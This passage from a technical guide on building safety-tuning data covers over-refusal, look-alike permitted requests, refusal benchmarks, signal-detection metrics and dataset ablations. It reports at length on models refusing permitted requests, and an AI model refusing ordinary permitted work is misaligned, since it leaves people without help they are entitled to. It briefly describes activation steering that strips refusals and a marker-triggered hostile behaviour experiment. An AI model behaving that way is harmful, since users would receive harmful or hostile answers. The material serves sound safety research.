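|---|---|---|---|
| *RNR*, Llama 2 7B on Alpaca | 47.1% | 37.1% | 64.7% |
| *RNR*, Llama 2 7B on UltraChat | 52.6% | 42.5% | 66.3% |
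| *RNR*, Llama 2 13B on Alpaca | 61.9% | 48.2% | 69.3% |
| Lee and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 3.88 | 3.87 | 4.17 |
| Jeong and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 3.98 | 3.89 | 4.21 |
| Jeong and colleagues, Phi-4 | 4.26 | 4.23 | 4.54 |

Specific prompts did best in every comparison, but results for the default varied. In *RNR*, the default lowered scores by 10 to 14 percentage points compared with no system prompt. In the other two studies, it made little difference. The drop in *RNR* is probably not a general loss of ability, because on IFEval, which tests rules in the user's message, the Alpaca models met every rule in 27.7% of cases with the fixed prompt and 26.8% without it. One possible reason for the difference is that a model learns to ignore the system prompt if it always contains the same sentence.

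Lee and colleagues drew their defaults at random from a list of published ones, so their model saw several wordings. That may explain why the defaults did so little harm, and it is a reason to use a few neutral sentences instead of one. The evidence is weak because the studies also used different models and scoring methods. A strict test of whether a response meets every rule may reveal failures that don't show up in a five-point score.

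Part of the benefit of specific system prompts came from writing new responses under them. When Jeong and colleagues added specific prompts but kept the old responses, Llama scored 4.09. With new responses, it scored 4.21. A builder who borrows a specific prompt for a harmful row should therefore make sure that the refusal also follows the prompt's rules, including any limit on length or format.

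All three studies put a default in every row, whereas the balanced example has a default in 31% of rows. *RNR* found that just 1,000 rows with specific prompts were enough to significantly improve rule-following compared with both baselines. The example has 6,905 such rows, so the target model should still learn to follow system prompts well, although nobody has tested this mixture.

The main reason to give benign rows the default prompt is to keep the model from learning to associate that prompt with refusals. The default rows aren't essential for teaching a model to work without a system prompt. Lee and colleagues trained a model called Janus only on rows with specific prompts, and its score dropped only slightly when they tested it without system prompts.

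### Refusing in different roles

A neutral default gives the model almost no role, so refusals taught only under the default might not carry over to a tutor, a fictional character or a customer-service agent. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) offers some evidence for this. Zhong and Li had two models answer questions under system prompts that called for either a compliant or a non-compliant character, and measured the difference in the models' internal activity. They then added the compliant pattern to that activity while giving the models the 313 StrongReject prompts.

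Refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the pattern at a suitable layer brought Llama's refusals back to 96.8%, but removing a random pattern had no effect. Most of Llama's lost refusals didn't turn into harmful answers. With the compliant pattern, 56% of its responses were incoherent or leaked only part of the harmful content, and 42% were classed as getting around the refusal.

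Both models had the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." throughout the experiment. Llama's 97.4% shows that a model can refuse reliably under a neutral default. The rest of the result is harder to apply to a dataset, because Zhong and Li changed the models' activity directly, probably more forcefully than a written role would. They also studied only two fairly small models that had already learned to refuse.

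Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to give all 200 moved harmful rows the same few roles. Some should have a role that stresses obedience, such as an assistant that "answers every customer without argument", followed by a refusal if the request breaks a rule that no developer may change. Benign requests should also appear with these roles, but with helpful answers, or the model may learn to refuse because of the role.

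## Adding permitted requests that resemble harmful ones

Words in a request can become cues for refusal, just as a default system prompt can. Suppose "kill" appears in 42 rows of a dataset, 40 of them harmful requests with refusals and two of them harmless requests with answers. A model that relies on the word alone and nearly always refuses will match almost every row, so training will do little to teach it that killing a person differs from killing a process (stopping a running program).

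Now suppose the builder adds 38 permitted requests that contain "kill", so that the word appears in 40 harmful rows and 40 permitted ones. For a model that goes by the word alone, the lowest possible loss on the choice between refusing and answering is

−40 ln(40/42) − 2 ln(2/42) ≈ 8.0

before the addition and

−80 ln(1/2) ≈ 55.5

after it. A model that uses the rest of the request can bring either total close to zero, so the extra rows give training about seven times as much loss to remove by learning the difference.

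The most useful permitted requests differ from a harmful one only in what the user intends. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a person?" differ only in the object, so only the object can explain why one gets an answer and the other a refusal. If the permitted request were a long paragraph about software, the model could tell the two apart by length. López-Ávila and colleagues keep the subject constant in their paired political prompts for the same reason.

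### Two standard tests and where models stand

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts for *XSTEST*, 25 for each of ten types of prompt that resemble harmful ones. The types include words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), figures of speech, violence in video games and private details of fictional characters. They then edited these prompts as little as possible to make 200 unsafe ones. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

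In 2023, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. When asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it declined to give such advice "whether in a video game or in real life", so it had evidently processed the context but refused anyway. Röttger and colleagues call this oversensitivity to particular words lexical overfitting.

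*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test, with 80,000 permitted prompts generated using language models. It includes a hard subset of about 1,300 prompts that several leading models had refused, and a separate set of 600 harmful prompts. Across 32 models, refusal rates on the harmful prompts and the hard permitted ones had a rank correlation of 0.89, so models that refused more of the harmful prompts generally refused more of the permitted ones too.

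Current models rarely refuse the permitted prompts in XSTest, but they refuse those in the harder sets more often. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models in August 2026 on the permitted prompts from both tests and a newer set from *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused in its own words.

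| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard subset | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

On XSTest, 0.4% is one prompt. The other two columns overstate how often ordinary users are refused, because both sets over-represent prompts that earlier models refused. Those columns also exclude calls that a provider's filter blocked. Anthropic's filter blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench prompts before Opus 5 could answer, nearly three times as many as the model itself refused.

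XSTest is still useful for catching a newly tuned model that reacts to single words. According to *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), several of five models refused more on XSTest than on OR-Bench. But XSTest is a poor guide to harder cases. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), scores on newly generated look-alikes had a rank correlation of 0.60 with scores on the older OR-Bench and −0.16 with scores on XSTest, also an older test. In the same study, the Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but complied with only 78–84% of permitted prompts.

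Models can refuse harmless requests much more often in specialist fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that refusals of benign biology research prompts rose from 32.9% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 76.6% with Opus 4.7. Opus 4.5 already refused all the dual-use requests, so the newer model could not refuse more of them. The builder of a biology assistant therefore needs permitted biology requests that resemble harmful ones, which general tests are unlikely to supply.

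### Making the rows

It is easiest to start with a harmful request already in the dataset, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." The builder changes the intent but keeps as many of the words as possible, which might give "Write a step-by-step guide to stopping people from breaking into a house."

Setting the original request in a film would not make it harmless, because a burglar could still use the resulting guide. Cui and colleagues found that their generator often made such fictional versions or inserted words like "legal" and "safe", so they instructed it to do neither. In training data, these shortcuts could teach a model that a phrase like "in a film" makes any request acceptable.

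The FalseReject pipeline makes harder harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones through repeated attempts. One model writes a prompt using people, objects and concepts taken from harmful requests, and a second judges whether it is unsafe. Several others try to answer it. The pipeline keeps the prompt only if at least one of them refuses and a final check finds it harmless. Otherwise the first model tries again using the feedback.

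The next step is to verify that the builder's policy permits the request. Cui and colleagues used a majority vote of three models, which passed 96% of the safe prompts and 16% of the harmful ones. If 10% of the rewritten prompts are harmful before the vote, the harmful share afterwards is

(0.10 × 0.16) / (0.10 × 0.16 + 0.90 × 0.96) ≈ 1.8%.

If 30% of the requests are harmful before the vote, 6.7% of those that pass are still harmful, so the vote can't make up for careless rewriting. Letting a harmful request through also matters more in training than in a test, because the training row would pair it with a helpful answer. Even for testing, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses only 962 OR-Bench prompts that survived manual filtering.

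Human reviewers should check the cases where a model is least certain. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes how IBM used an early version of its guard models to score about 11,000 new examples. The team sent annotators 1,000 for which the model's confidence in "safe" and "unsafe" was close, and three people labelled each one. A dataset builder can use the same method to choose which requests that resemble harmful ones to review.

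The row then needs a real answer. FalseReject's answers distinguish the safe reading of a request from the unsafe one, answer the safe reading in detail and explain the concern about the unsafe one. This suits the question about igniting fireworks but would be absurd for the one about the Python process, where the user needs a single command. If every answer to a look-alike request contains a warning, the target model will learn to add warnings even when they aren't needed.

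Finally, the builder removes training rows that overlap with the test sets. Exact matching misses some of this overlap, because OR-Bench contains up to five rewrites of each harmful seed prompt, and training on one makes the others easier. All versions of a seed should stay together in either the training set or the test set. OR-Bench's hard subset comes from its full set of 80,000 prompts, so a builder who trains on prompts from the full set can no longer use the subset as a fair test.

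### A second gap

The generator may also refuse permitted requests that resemble harmful ones. Cui and colleagues could not use safety-trained models such as GPT-4 to write their harmful seeds, so they used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with fewer restrictions. A builder who starts from existing harmful rows doesn't need to generate seeds, but still needs answers to the permitted requests. At the rate in the table, Claude Haiku 4.5 would refuse about 450 of 1,000 FalseReject requests.

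The lost rows would be the most valuable ones, since training on a look-alike that every model already answers has little effect. Deleting the refusals leaves only easy look-alikes, while keeping them trains the over-refusal that the rows were meant to correct. Retrying is unlikely to solve the problem, because Jordan found that a model that refused a request once usually refused it again. Dataset builders should instead choose a generator with a low measured refusal rate on look-alikes, and have people answer the requests it still refuses.

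### Four remedies

*FalseReject* adds permitted requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data and leaves the loss unchanged. The researchers tuned small pretrained models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 examples from their set of about 15,000, and measured the share of permitted prompts that got a full answer or a safe partial one. For Llama-3-8B, adding the FalseReject examples raised the share from 57% to 99% on FalseReject's own human-checked test prompts and from 45% to 65% on the hard OR-Bench prompts. The OR-Bench result is the better guide, because the same pipeline generated FalseReject's training and test prompts.

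Adding only permitted requests did not reduce safety, and it greatly improved safety in models tuned on reasoning data. Llama-3-8B's share of safe responses on StrongReject rose from 38% to 100%, probably because the added answers showed how to handle the unsafe reading of a request. But the scoring counts a safe partial answer as a success on both harmful and permitted prompts, so it favours models that hedge.

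Lu and colleagues tackle the similarity K that makes refusals spread from harmful requests to look-alikes. Their method, contrastive refinement, adds a stage before ordinary safety tuning. It uses 250 safe prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones, and needs no answers to either. At a middle layer of the model, a separate loss pulls prompts of the same kind together and pushes the two kinds apart, while the later layers stay frozen. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers prove that

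K(x′, x) ≤ c h(x′)ᵀ Q h(x) + Δ,

where h is the model's internal activity at that layer, c and Q set how strongly two patterns of activity interact, and Δ is a small error. Making the activity for the two kinds of prompt less alike lowers the limit on K, so later training on refusals should affect look-alikes less.

The researchers also tried adding the XSTest prompts to the tuning data as ordinary rows. The table gives the percentage of OR-Bench prompts that each model complied with.

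| Model | Safety tuning alone | With look-alike rows | With the contrastive stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72 | 69 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 | 53 | 71 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59 | 59 | 85 |

The two larger models lost at most 2 percentage points of safety compared with safety tuning alone, and the smallest gained 9. But answer quality fell. A judge model picked the larger models' answers over those from ordinary safety tuning only about 46% of the time, and Llama's score on a science quiz dropped from 45% to 39%. The XSTest results were 93% or better, but the method trained on those prompts, so these results don't show that it works on other prompts.

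Good selection can make a small set go a long way. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, built a set of 2,400 rows called LIS, half harmful requests and half look-alikes. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics such as biological weapons. A feature counted as safety-related if it was active more often in safety data than in general data. The selection repeatedly took the prompt x with the highest value of

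(number of new safety features covered by x) / (number of words in x).

Dividing by length matters because long prompts activate more features. A 17-word question about escaping punishment for corporate fraud ranked 8th, while a rambling 212-word request with a single harmful theme ranked 18,773rd. For the half containing harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, a model rewrote selected OR-Bench prompts until a guard model flagged them but a stronger model judged them harmless. A professional annotator approved 91% of a sample of 200.

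The next table shows why both halves are necessary. The researchers further tuned a Llama-3.1-8B model that had previously been tuned only on Alpaca data, and averaged the results over several tests.

| Training set | Rows | Harmful prompts handled safely | Permitted look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIS, both halves | 2,400 | 95.6% | 72.3% |
| Harmful requests only | 2,400 | 97.9% | 43.5% |
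| Look-alikes only | 2,400 | 72.6% | 81.9% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, harmful requests only | 19,000 | 98.0% | 50.8% |
| WildJailbreak, both kinds | 262,000 | 89.3% | 71.5% |

LIS gave the best overall balance but not the best result on every test. After training on LIS, the Llama model refused 34.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 6.4% after training on WildJailbreak. On FalseReject, the refusal rates were 10.5% with LIS and 48.7% with WildJailbreak. LIS uses FalseReject's rewriting method, which may explain part of that result. The small set also protected less well against some jailbreaks (attempts to trick the model). A Qwen 3.5 model trained on it gave unsafe responses to 26.2% of the prompts in one jailbreak set, compared with 8.8% after training on TRIDENT-Edge.

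Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, change the loss and add no look-alikes. Ordinary training minimises an average, so good results on easy rows can hide bad ones on hard rows. Their method keeps the model close to a helpful reference model, subject to a limit on every row:

π(refusal | x) ≥ ε₁ for each harmful request x,

π(refusal | x) ≤ ε₂ for each permitted request x.

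Each row's weight grows while the row breaks its limit, so training concentrates on the difficult cases. On an early 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the method reached 100% refusal of held-out harmful prompts with a 5% loss in win rate on ordinary instructions. Methods that constrained only the average lost 9% at the same refusal rate. The permitted requests were ordinary Alpaca instructions, and the researchers report no test on look-alikes. A builder could place look-alikes under the second limit, but nobody seems to have shown that this works better than training on them normally.

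| Remedy | New data | Change to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| FalseReject | Look-alikes with answers | None |
| Contrastive refinement | Look-alike and harmful prompts, without answers | A separate loss in an extra stage |
| LIS | Look-alikes with answers and selected harmful rows | None |
| Limits on each row | None required | A limit and a weight for every row |

A builder who publishes a dataset for others to train on can use only two of these four approaches, FalseReject's and LIS's, because the others require control of the training code. The builder can also remove the refusal statement and keep the rationale, which changes only the data and needs no new requests.

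### How many look-alikes to add

Adding a few look-alikes can sometimes reduce over-refusal substantially. Yuan and colleagues' decoupled training increased over-refusal, and 200 look-alikes, about 0.3% of the rows, undid the increase. Other mixtures use larger shares. FalseReject rows made up about 10% of their mixture, and look-alikes make up half of LIS.

No single percentage of look-alikes works in all these settings. Lu and colleagues added the same 250 look-alikes to the same 21,000 rows for three models, and compliance on OR-Bench fell by 3 points in one, rose by 19 in another and stayed the same in the third. The right amount depends on how readily the model already refuses, how many refusals the look-alikes have to offset and how varied they are. Bianchi and colleagues found that over-refusal grew with the number of safety rows, so a builder who doubles the refusals will probably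 need more look-alikes.

Counting look-alikes per harmful row within each topic therefore makes more sense than counting them as a share of the whole dataset. For example, five hundred look-alikes about weapons will do little to stop a model from refusing every question about privacy.

A builder can find a workable number of look-alikes with a short sweep. With 500 harmful rows in a dataset of 10,000, the builder could try 0, 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 look-alikes, removing ordinary rows to keep the total constant. Each larger set should contain the smaller ones, so that a lucky batch of prompts doesn't decide the result. Training twice at each number takes ten runs. A first pass on a smaller model takes less compute, but the builder should repeat the best two numbers on the target model, since Lu and colleagues' 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models responded so differently.

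The builder sets the highest acceptable rate of harmful compliance before seeing the results. Among the doses that stay below it, the best choice is usually the smallest one after which refusals of look-alikes stop falling noticeably. Small differences mean little. If a model refuses 10% of 250 test prompts, the standard error is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 250) ≈ 1.9 percentage points,

so two doses need to differ by about 5 points before the gap is convincing, and variation between training runs adds to that. If harmful compliance passes the limit while over-refusal is still high, adding more of the same rows won't help. The builder then needs closer pairs, better answers or one of the methods that change the loss.

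## Testing the trained model and tracing failures to the data

The mixture that does best in a sweep over look-alikes can still produce a model that refuses only under one system prompt or only in English, because averages hide such faults. To find them, the builder varies the kind of request and the system prompt separately, keeping everything else the same.

### Twelve combinations

Three kinds of request and four system prompts make twelve combinations. With 200 requests of each kind, the test takes 2,400 responses. Each request appears under all four prompts, so a consistent difference between columns must come from the prompt. Each cell of the table gives the dataset fault that a bad result there would suggest.

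| Request | No system prompt | Default used in filling | Specific role | Safety-worded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Few refusals: too few refusal rows, or none without a system prompt | Far more refusals than in other columns: the default appears mostly with refusals | Few refusals: harmful rows rarely have specific prompts | Fewer refusals than with no prompt: many benign rows contained safety wording |
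| Look-alike | Many refusals: too few permitted look-alikes | More refusals than with no prompt: the default has become a cue | Refusals in some roles only: those roles appear mostly with refusals | A very large rise: safety wording appeared mostly with refusals |
| Ordinary | Refusals or nonsense: stray refusals or poor responses in the data | Refusals: the cue outweighs a plainly harmless request | Answers that ignore the role's rules: too few specific prompts | Refusals: the same fault as for look-alikes, but stronger |

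Some difference between columns is normal. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on unsafe requests with and without a system prompt. A prompt that asked only for helpfulness lowered compliance by 2 to 11 percentage points, and one that also stressed safety lowered it by 8 to 16. The builder therefore needs a control, such as a model trained on the same data without the filled rows, and should look for differences that are absent in the control.

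The role column needs several roles, because a builder who tests only a cooking tutor could miss a fault that appears in other roles. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 small and medium-sized models to do harmless labelling tasks while playing one of 15 personas, defined by gender, race, religion or disability. When rating how offensive a text was, Gemma2-9B refused 13.18% of the time with a persona and almost never without one. Average refusal rates across models ranged from about 4% for an able-bodied persona to 14.67% for a Black one. The task and the model mattered more than the persona, though, and Qwen2.5-32B never refused.

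The ordinary requests also help testers avoid mistaking incoherence for safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of tuned models that answer safety questions incoherently, which makes any safety label unreliable. If a model also produces nonsense when asked for a soup recipe, its low rate of harmful answers is no evidence that it has learned to refuse.

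A fifth column with a paraphrase of the default system prompt is easy to add. If refusals rise under the exact default but not under "You are an assistant who helps people", the model has learned the exact wording as a cue. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes tests of this sort on models trained under a particular system prompt, with that prompt absent, restored and paraphrased.

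### Discriminability and response bias

A model can refuse more harmful requests because it has become better at recognising them, or just because it refuses more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates the two. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of permitted requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Discriminability is

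d′ = z(H) − z(F),

and response bias, also called the criterion, is

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

The higher d′ is, the better the model's refusals separate harmful requests from permitted ones. The model leans towards refusing if c is negative and towards answering if c is positive.

| Model | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| B | 97% | 25% | 2.56 | −0.60 |
| C | 97% | 10% | 3.16 | −0.30 |

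Model B refuses more harmful requests than model A, but only because it refuses more requests overall. It is no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Model C has the same H as model B but a higher d′, so it distinguishes them better. Reporting only H would rank B and C equally.

Rates of 0% and 100% make z infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests. With this correction, a perfect model gets a d′ of 5.16 with 100 requests of each kind but 3.96 with 20, so the builder should compare only cells of the same size. It also makes sense to calculate F separately for look-alikes and ordinary requests, because many easy requests would inflate d′.

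Wrong labels in the test set can distort results more than a small sample can. For *How I Aligned Your Model*, safety experts checked generated test prompts in 11 languages. They agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the benign ones, often because a softened or fictional version still seemed harmful. If every disputed label were wrong, a model that truly refused 90% of harmful requests and 10% of permitted ones would appear to refuse about 83% and 38%, and its d′ would drop from 2.56 to 1.25.

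Poor discrimination and a misplaced criterion may also need different repairs. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied when models decide to act, for example by calling a tool. Two models scored 0.65 and 0.64 for accuracy on one test, but the first rarely called the tool and the second called it most of the time. The researchers then trained four models on correct answers to questions about whether a tool would help in a given situation. This improved discrimination, shifted the criterion, and raised accuracy on new questions of the same kind by 17 to 24 percentage points. In another experiment, they pushed a model's internal activity towards acting and trained a copy to imitate the result. This shifted the criterion without significantly changing discrimination, and accuracy rose by only 1 to 5 points.

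By analogy, a low d′ suggests that the dataset needs closer pairs of harmful and permitted requests with correct responses, while a poor c with a good d′ suggests that it needs a different proportion of refusals. The improvement in discrimination did not carry over to other tests, which is a reason to collect pairs in every topic where d′ is low. Dong and colleagues did not study refusals of harmful requests, so the analogy is loose.

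### How system prompts change the two quantities

Gupta and Tanwisuth applied these measures to system prompts in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (November 2026). They wrote prompts with eight different priorities:

- answer directly
- refuse unsafe requests
- ask for clarification
- rely on evidence
- follow higher-ranking instructions
- distrust instructions in quoted text
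- give safe help
- treat harmful text as material to analyse

The system prompts expressed each priority at three levels of clarity. A vague prompt named the priority, an explicit one stated when it applied, and the clearest added what to do in uncertain cases. Each level had three wordings for each priority, making 72 system prompts in total. Another condition had no system prompt.

The researchers tested 13 models. Ten open models received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests from HarmBench and XSTest under every prompt. Because of the cost, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 of the XSTest requests. A small Llama model labelled each response from its text alone, and only explicit refusals counted towards H and F.

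The next table gives each effect's strength as partial η², the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. It ranges from 0 to 1.

| Factor | Effect on d′ | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Priority of the system prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of the system prompt | 0.014, not significant | 0.188 |

System prompts mainly changed how readily the models refused. The average c was 0.553 under prompts to answer directly and 0.302 under prompts to refuse, and it was lower under prompts to refuse for all 13 models. At a typical d′ of 2.37, this shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 81%, and refusals of permitted requests from about 4% to 7%. Clearer prompts also lowered the average c, from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for the clearest, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

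Differences between models were much larger. Among the ten open models, d′ ranged from 0.98 for a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to 3.02 for Gemma 4 31B. A developer can therefore use a system prompt to correct some excess caution or excess readiness to comply, but a model with a low d′ probably needs better training data. Higher H and F under the safety-worded prompt are also expected and don't indicate a fault in the dataset. A much lower c under a neutral default prompt is more suspicious, since that prompt contains no instruction to refuse.

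The averages for c are positive partly because clarifying questions and safe alternatives were scored as failures to refuse. A builder who wants safe completions should record harmful responses separately from refusals. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports both rates for a pretrained Olmo model, which refused 56.3% of XSTest's unsafe prompts and gave harmful responses to 27.3%. At least 16% of its responses to these prompts were therefore neither.

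The labels are the weakest part of the system prompt study. One person checked 105 responses from the three large commercial models and agreed with the automatic label on 68.6% of them. Of the 27 responses this person labelled as safe help, only five had the same automatic label, though a later review found mistakes in both the person's labels and the automatic ones. The commercial models' d′ values (4.08 for Gemini, 3.14 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.88 for Claude) aren't comparable with those of the open models, because they come from so few requests. The main pattern is more reliable, since it also appeared in an analysis of only the ten open models. Gupta and Tanwisuth changed the prompts given to existing models and didn't train any, so the effect of the same prompts in training data remains untested.

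### Results by category

If the builder calculates d′ and c over all harmful requests together, neither can show a gap in one subject. *SORRY-Bench* makes such gaps easier to find because it has ten requests in each of its 44 categories. Xie and colleagues built it after sorting ten earlier test sets into a shared set of categories and finding that some subjects, such as fraud, appeared about three times as often as self-harm.

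| Domain | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5 | Insults against a social group, threats |
| Help with crimes or torts | 19 | Fraud, self-harm, child-related crimes |
| Potentially inappropriate topics | 15 | Fake news, stereotypes, promotion of a religion |
| Potentially unqualified advice | 5 | Medical, legal and financial advice |

To test automatic judges, six of the researchers labelled 7,040 responses by hand as fulfilling or refusing the request. For each of the 440 requests, they labelled eight responses to the original wording and eight to altered versions, such as translations or versions with a persuasive argument added. They used 2,640 labels to train judges and 4,400 to test them. The scores below are Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, and 100 means perfect agreement.

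| Judge | Agreement with people | Time for one test run |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 37.3 | Almost none |
| WildGuard | 60.6 | 13 seconds |
| GPT-4o | 78.9 | 260 seconds |
| Mistral 7B, tuned on the human labels | 81.0 | 11 seconds |

A small model tuned on a few thousand labels can thus match a much larger one. However, the tuned Mistral was trained on labelled responses to every request in the test, so it may do worse on a builder's own requests. It also made familiar errors. For example, when a model wrote a false tweet about climate change and added a disclaimer, Mistral classified the response as a refusal.

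Across 56 models from 2024 and earlier, average compliance was 9% to 11% for harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, but 74% to 80% for legal advice and for promoting religious or ethical beliefs. The overall score doesn't show how compliance varies by category. A model that complied with all 40 requests in four categories and refused everything else would score 9.1%, and that pattern suggests four gaps in the training data. A model that complied with about one request in nearly every category would get the same score, but its pattern suggests scattered errors.

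High compliance can also be correct. One request in the legal category asks for help drafting a lease, which most policies would permit. The builder should therefore decide which of the 44 categories their policy permits before calculating anything, and count refusals in those categories towards F.

Ten requests in a category can reveal a large gap but can't rule one out. If a model complies with none of them, its true compliance rate could still be as high as about 26%. With 50 requests, that limit falls to about 6%. A builder should write extra requests for the categories that matter most.

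Training rows need the same category labels as the test so that a failure in one category can be traced to particular rows. The training data for *Think Before Refusal* (2025) does this, grouping harmful instructions into seven categories based partly on the *SORRY-Bench* taxonomy. Harm level is a useful second label. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses requests on ten topics at five levels of harm. Labeling a dataset this way would also show whether most of its severe requests had disappeared.

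### From symptom to data fault

When a trained model's behavior suggests a fault in the data, the builder can test for it with an ablation. The builder removes or changes one part of the data, trains again and compares the two models.

| Symptom | Likely fault in the data | Ablation | Result that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses mainly under the default prompt | The default fills rows whose requests are mostly harmful | Spread the default over benign rows and give some harmful rows specific prompts | c under the default moves close to c under specific roles |
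| Refuses a whole topic | Most rows on the topic are refusals | Replace some ordinary rows with permitted requests on the topic | Refusals of permitted requests fall on that topic and little elsewhere |
| Complies in one category | Harmful rows in that category are missing or have helpful answers | Replace some refusals from other categories with refusals in that one | Compliance falls there much more than elsewhere |
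| Refuses in English only | Nearly all refusal rows are in English | Translate some of the refusal rows and keep the total the same | Harmful answers fall in the added languages |
| Refuses more everywhere, with the same d′ | Too many refusals for the number of permitted requests | Replace half the refusals with ordinary rows | c rises and d′ changes little |

Two experiments in *Inoculation Prompting* by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) make the first fault more plausible. In one, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers, half in Spanish and half in French, and gave only the Spanish half the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." Without that prompt, the trained model reliably answered in French. If a default system prompt has the same effect, refusals taught only under it could be missing when a user supplies no system prompt.

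That result partly depended on the meaning of the prompt. In a related test, prompts that did not describe the behaviour failed to confine it, so a neutral default prompt may confine refusals less than one that mentions safety. But meaningless text can also become a cue. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code whose requests contained a special marker and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers more often when the marker was present.

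To detect refusal of a whole topic, the builder has to compare different requests within that topic. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) reports that models completely refused 64.30% of requests related to eating disorders and partly refused just 0.24%. The researchers couldn't tell from that total whether the refusals were right, so they broke it down by the type of request, the user's stated gender and the mention of an eating disorder. If a model refuses questions about recovery as often as requests for dangerous diets, the topic itself is probably triggering the refusals. López-Ávila and colleagues attribute topic-wide refusal to scarce or unreliable examples of permitted requests, which is why the ablation adds examples of permitted requests.

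A model can still refuse requests in a category missing from its refusal data, because refusals can spread from neighbouring subjects. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) built a filter for harmful training text without using any privacy examples. When harmful privacy rows were later added to the training data, the filter still kept the tuned model much safer than ordinary tuning did. The experiment tested a filter rather than missing refusals, but it is a good reason to run the ablation before writing hundreds of new rows.

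The total number of rows should stay the same in both versions, so that the amount of data doesn't affect the comparison. *HyperSafe* (2026), which presents a method for restoring safety to tuned models, includes an ablation in which leaving out the instruction-following data raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.05% to 4.88%, while leaving out any other category raised it to at most 0.15%. But the instruction-following data made up six of the 18 domains, and the other categories only two or three each, so some of the effect could have come from the amount of data removed.

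A model may refuse harmful requests only in English for at least two reasons. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) points out that it may have seen too little of another language in pretraining to recognise a harmful request, or too few refusals in that language during safety tuning. The ablation changes only the second, so if added refusals make no difference, the builder should check whether the model can answer ordinary questions in the language. *SORRY-Bench* contains examples of both failures. When requests were in Malayalam, Tamil or Marathi, compliance rose by 55 to 60 percentage points for Gemma 7B but fell by 28 to 58 points for Mistral 7B, which struggled with those languages.

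Adding languages to the training data can help. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, models trained only on high-resource languages consistently did worse on harmful prompts than models also trained on other languages. A generator may refuse to translate harmful requests, so the pipeline in *How I Aligned Your Model* replaces the harmful words in a request with labelled blanks. The generator translates this harmless template, and the pipeline then fills the blanks with either harmful or benign terms. The paired requests can serve as training rows or as a test of H and F in each language.

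The last row of the table has the clearest support. *Refuse without Refusal* increased the number of bare refusal statements in the training data from 256 to 2,048, and Llama's compliance with harmless XSTest prompts fell from 48% to 16%. Llama complied with almost none of the harmful prompts at either level, so most of the effect of the extra refusals was on permitted requests.

Each ablation requires at least two training runs, as in the look-alike sweep, so the builder should start with the symptom that affects the most users.

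### What the dataset card should record

A dataset card is a document published with a dataset that explains its contents and origin. People who train on the data see the finished rows but not the refusals that occurred during generation, so the card has to describe them. The entries below use the 10,000-row example, in which the generator refused to write 495 system prompts.

| Record | Example entry |
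|---|---|
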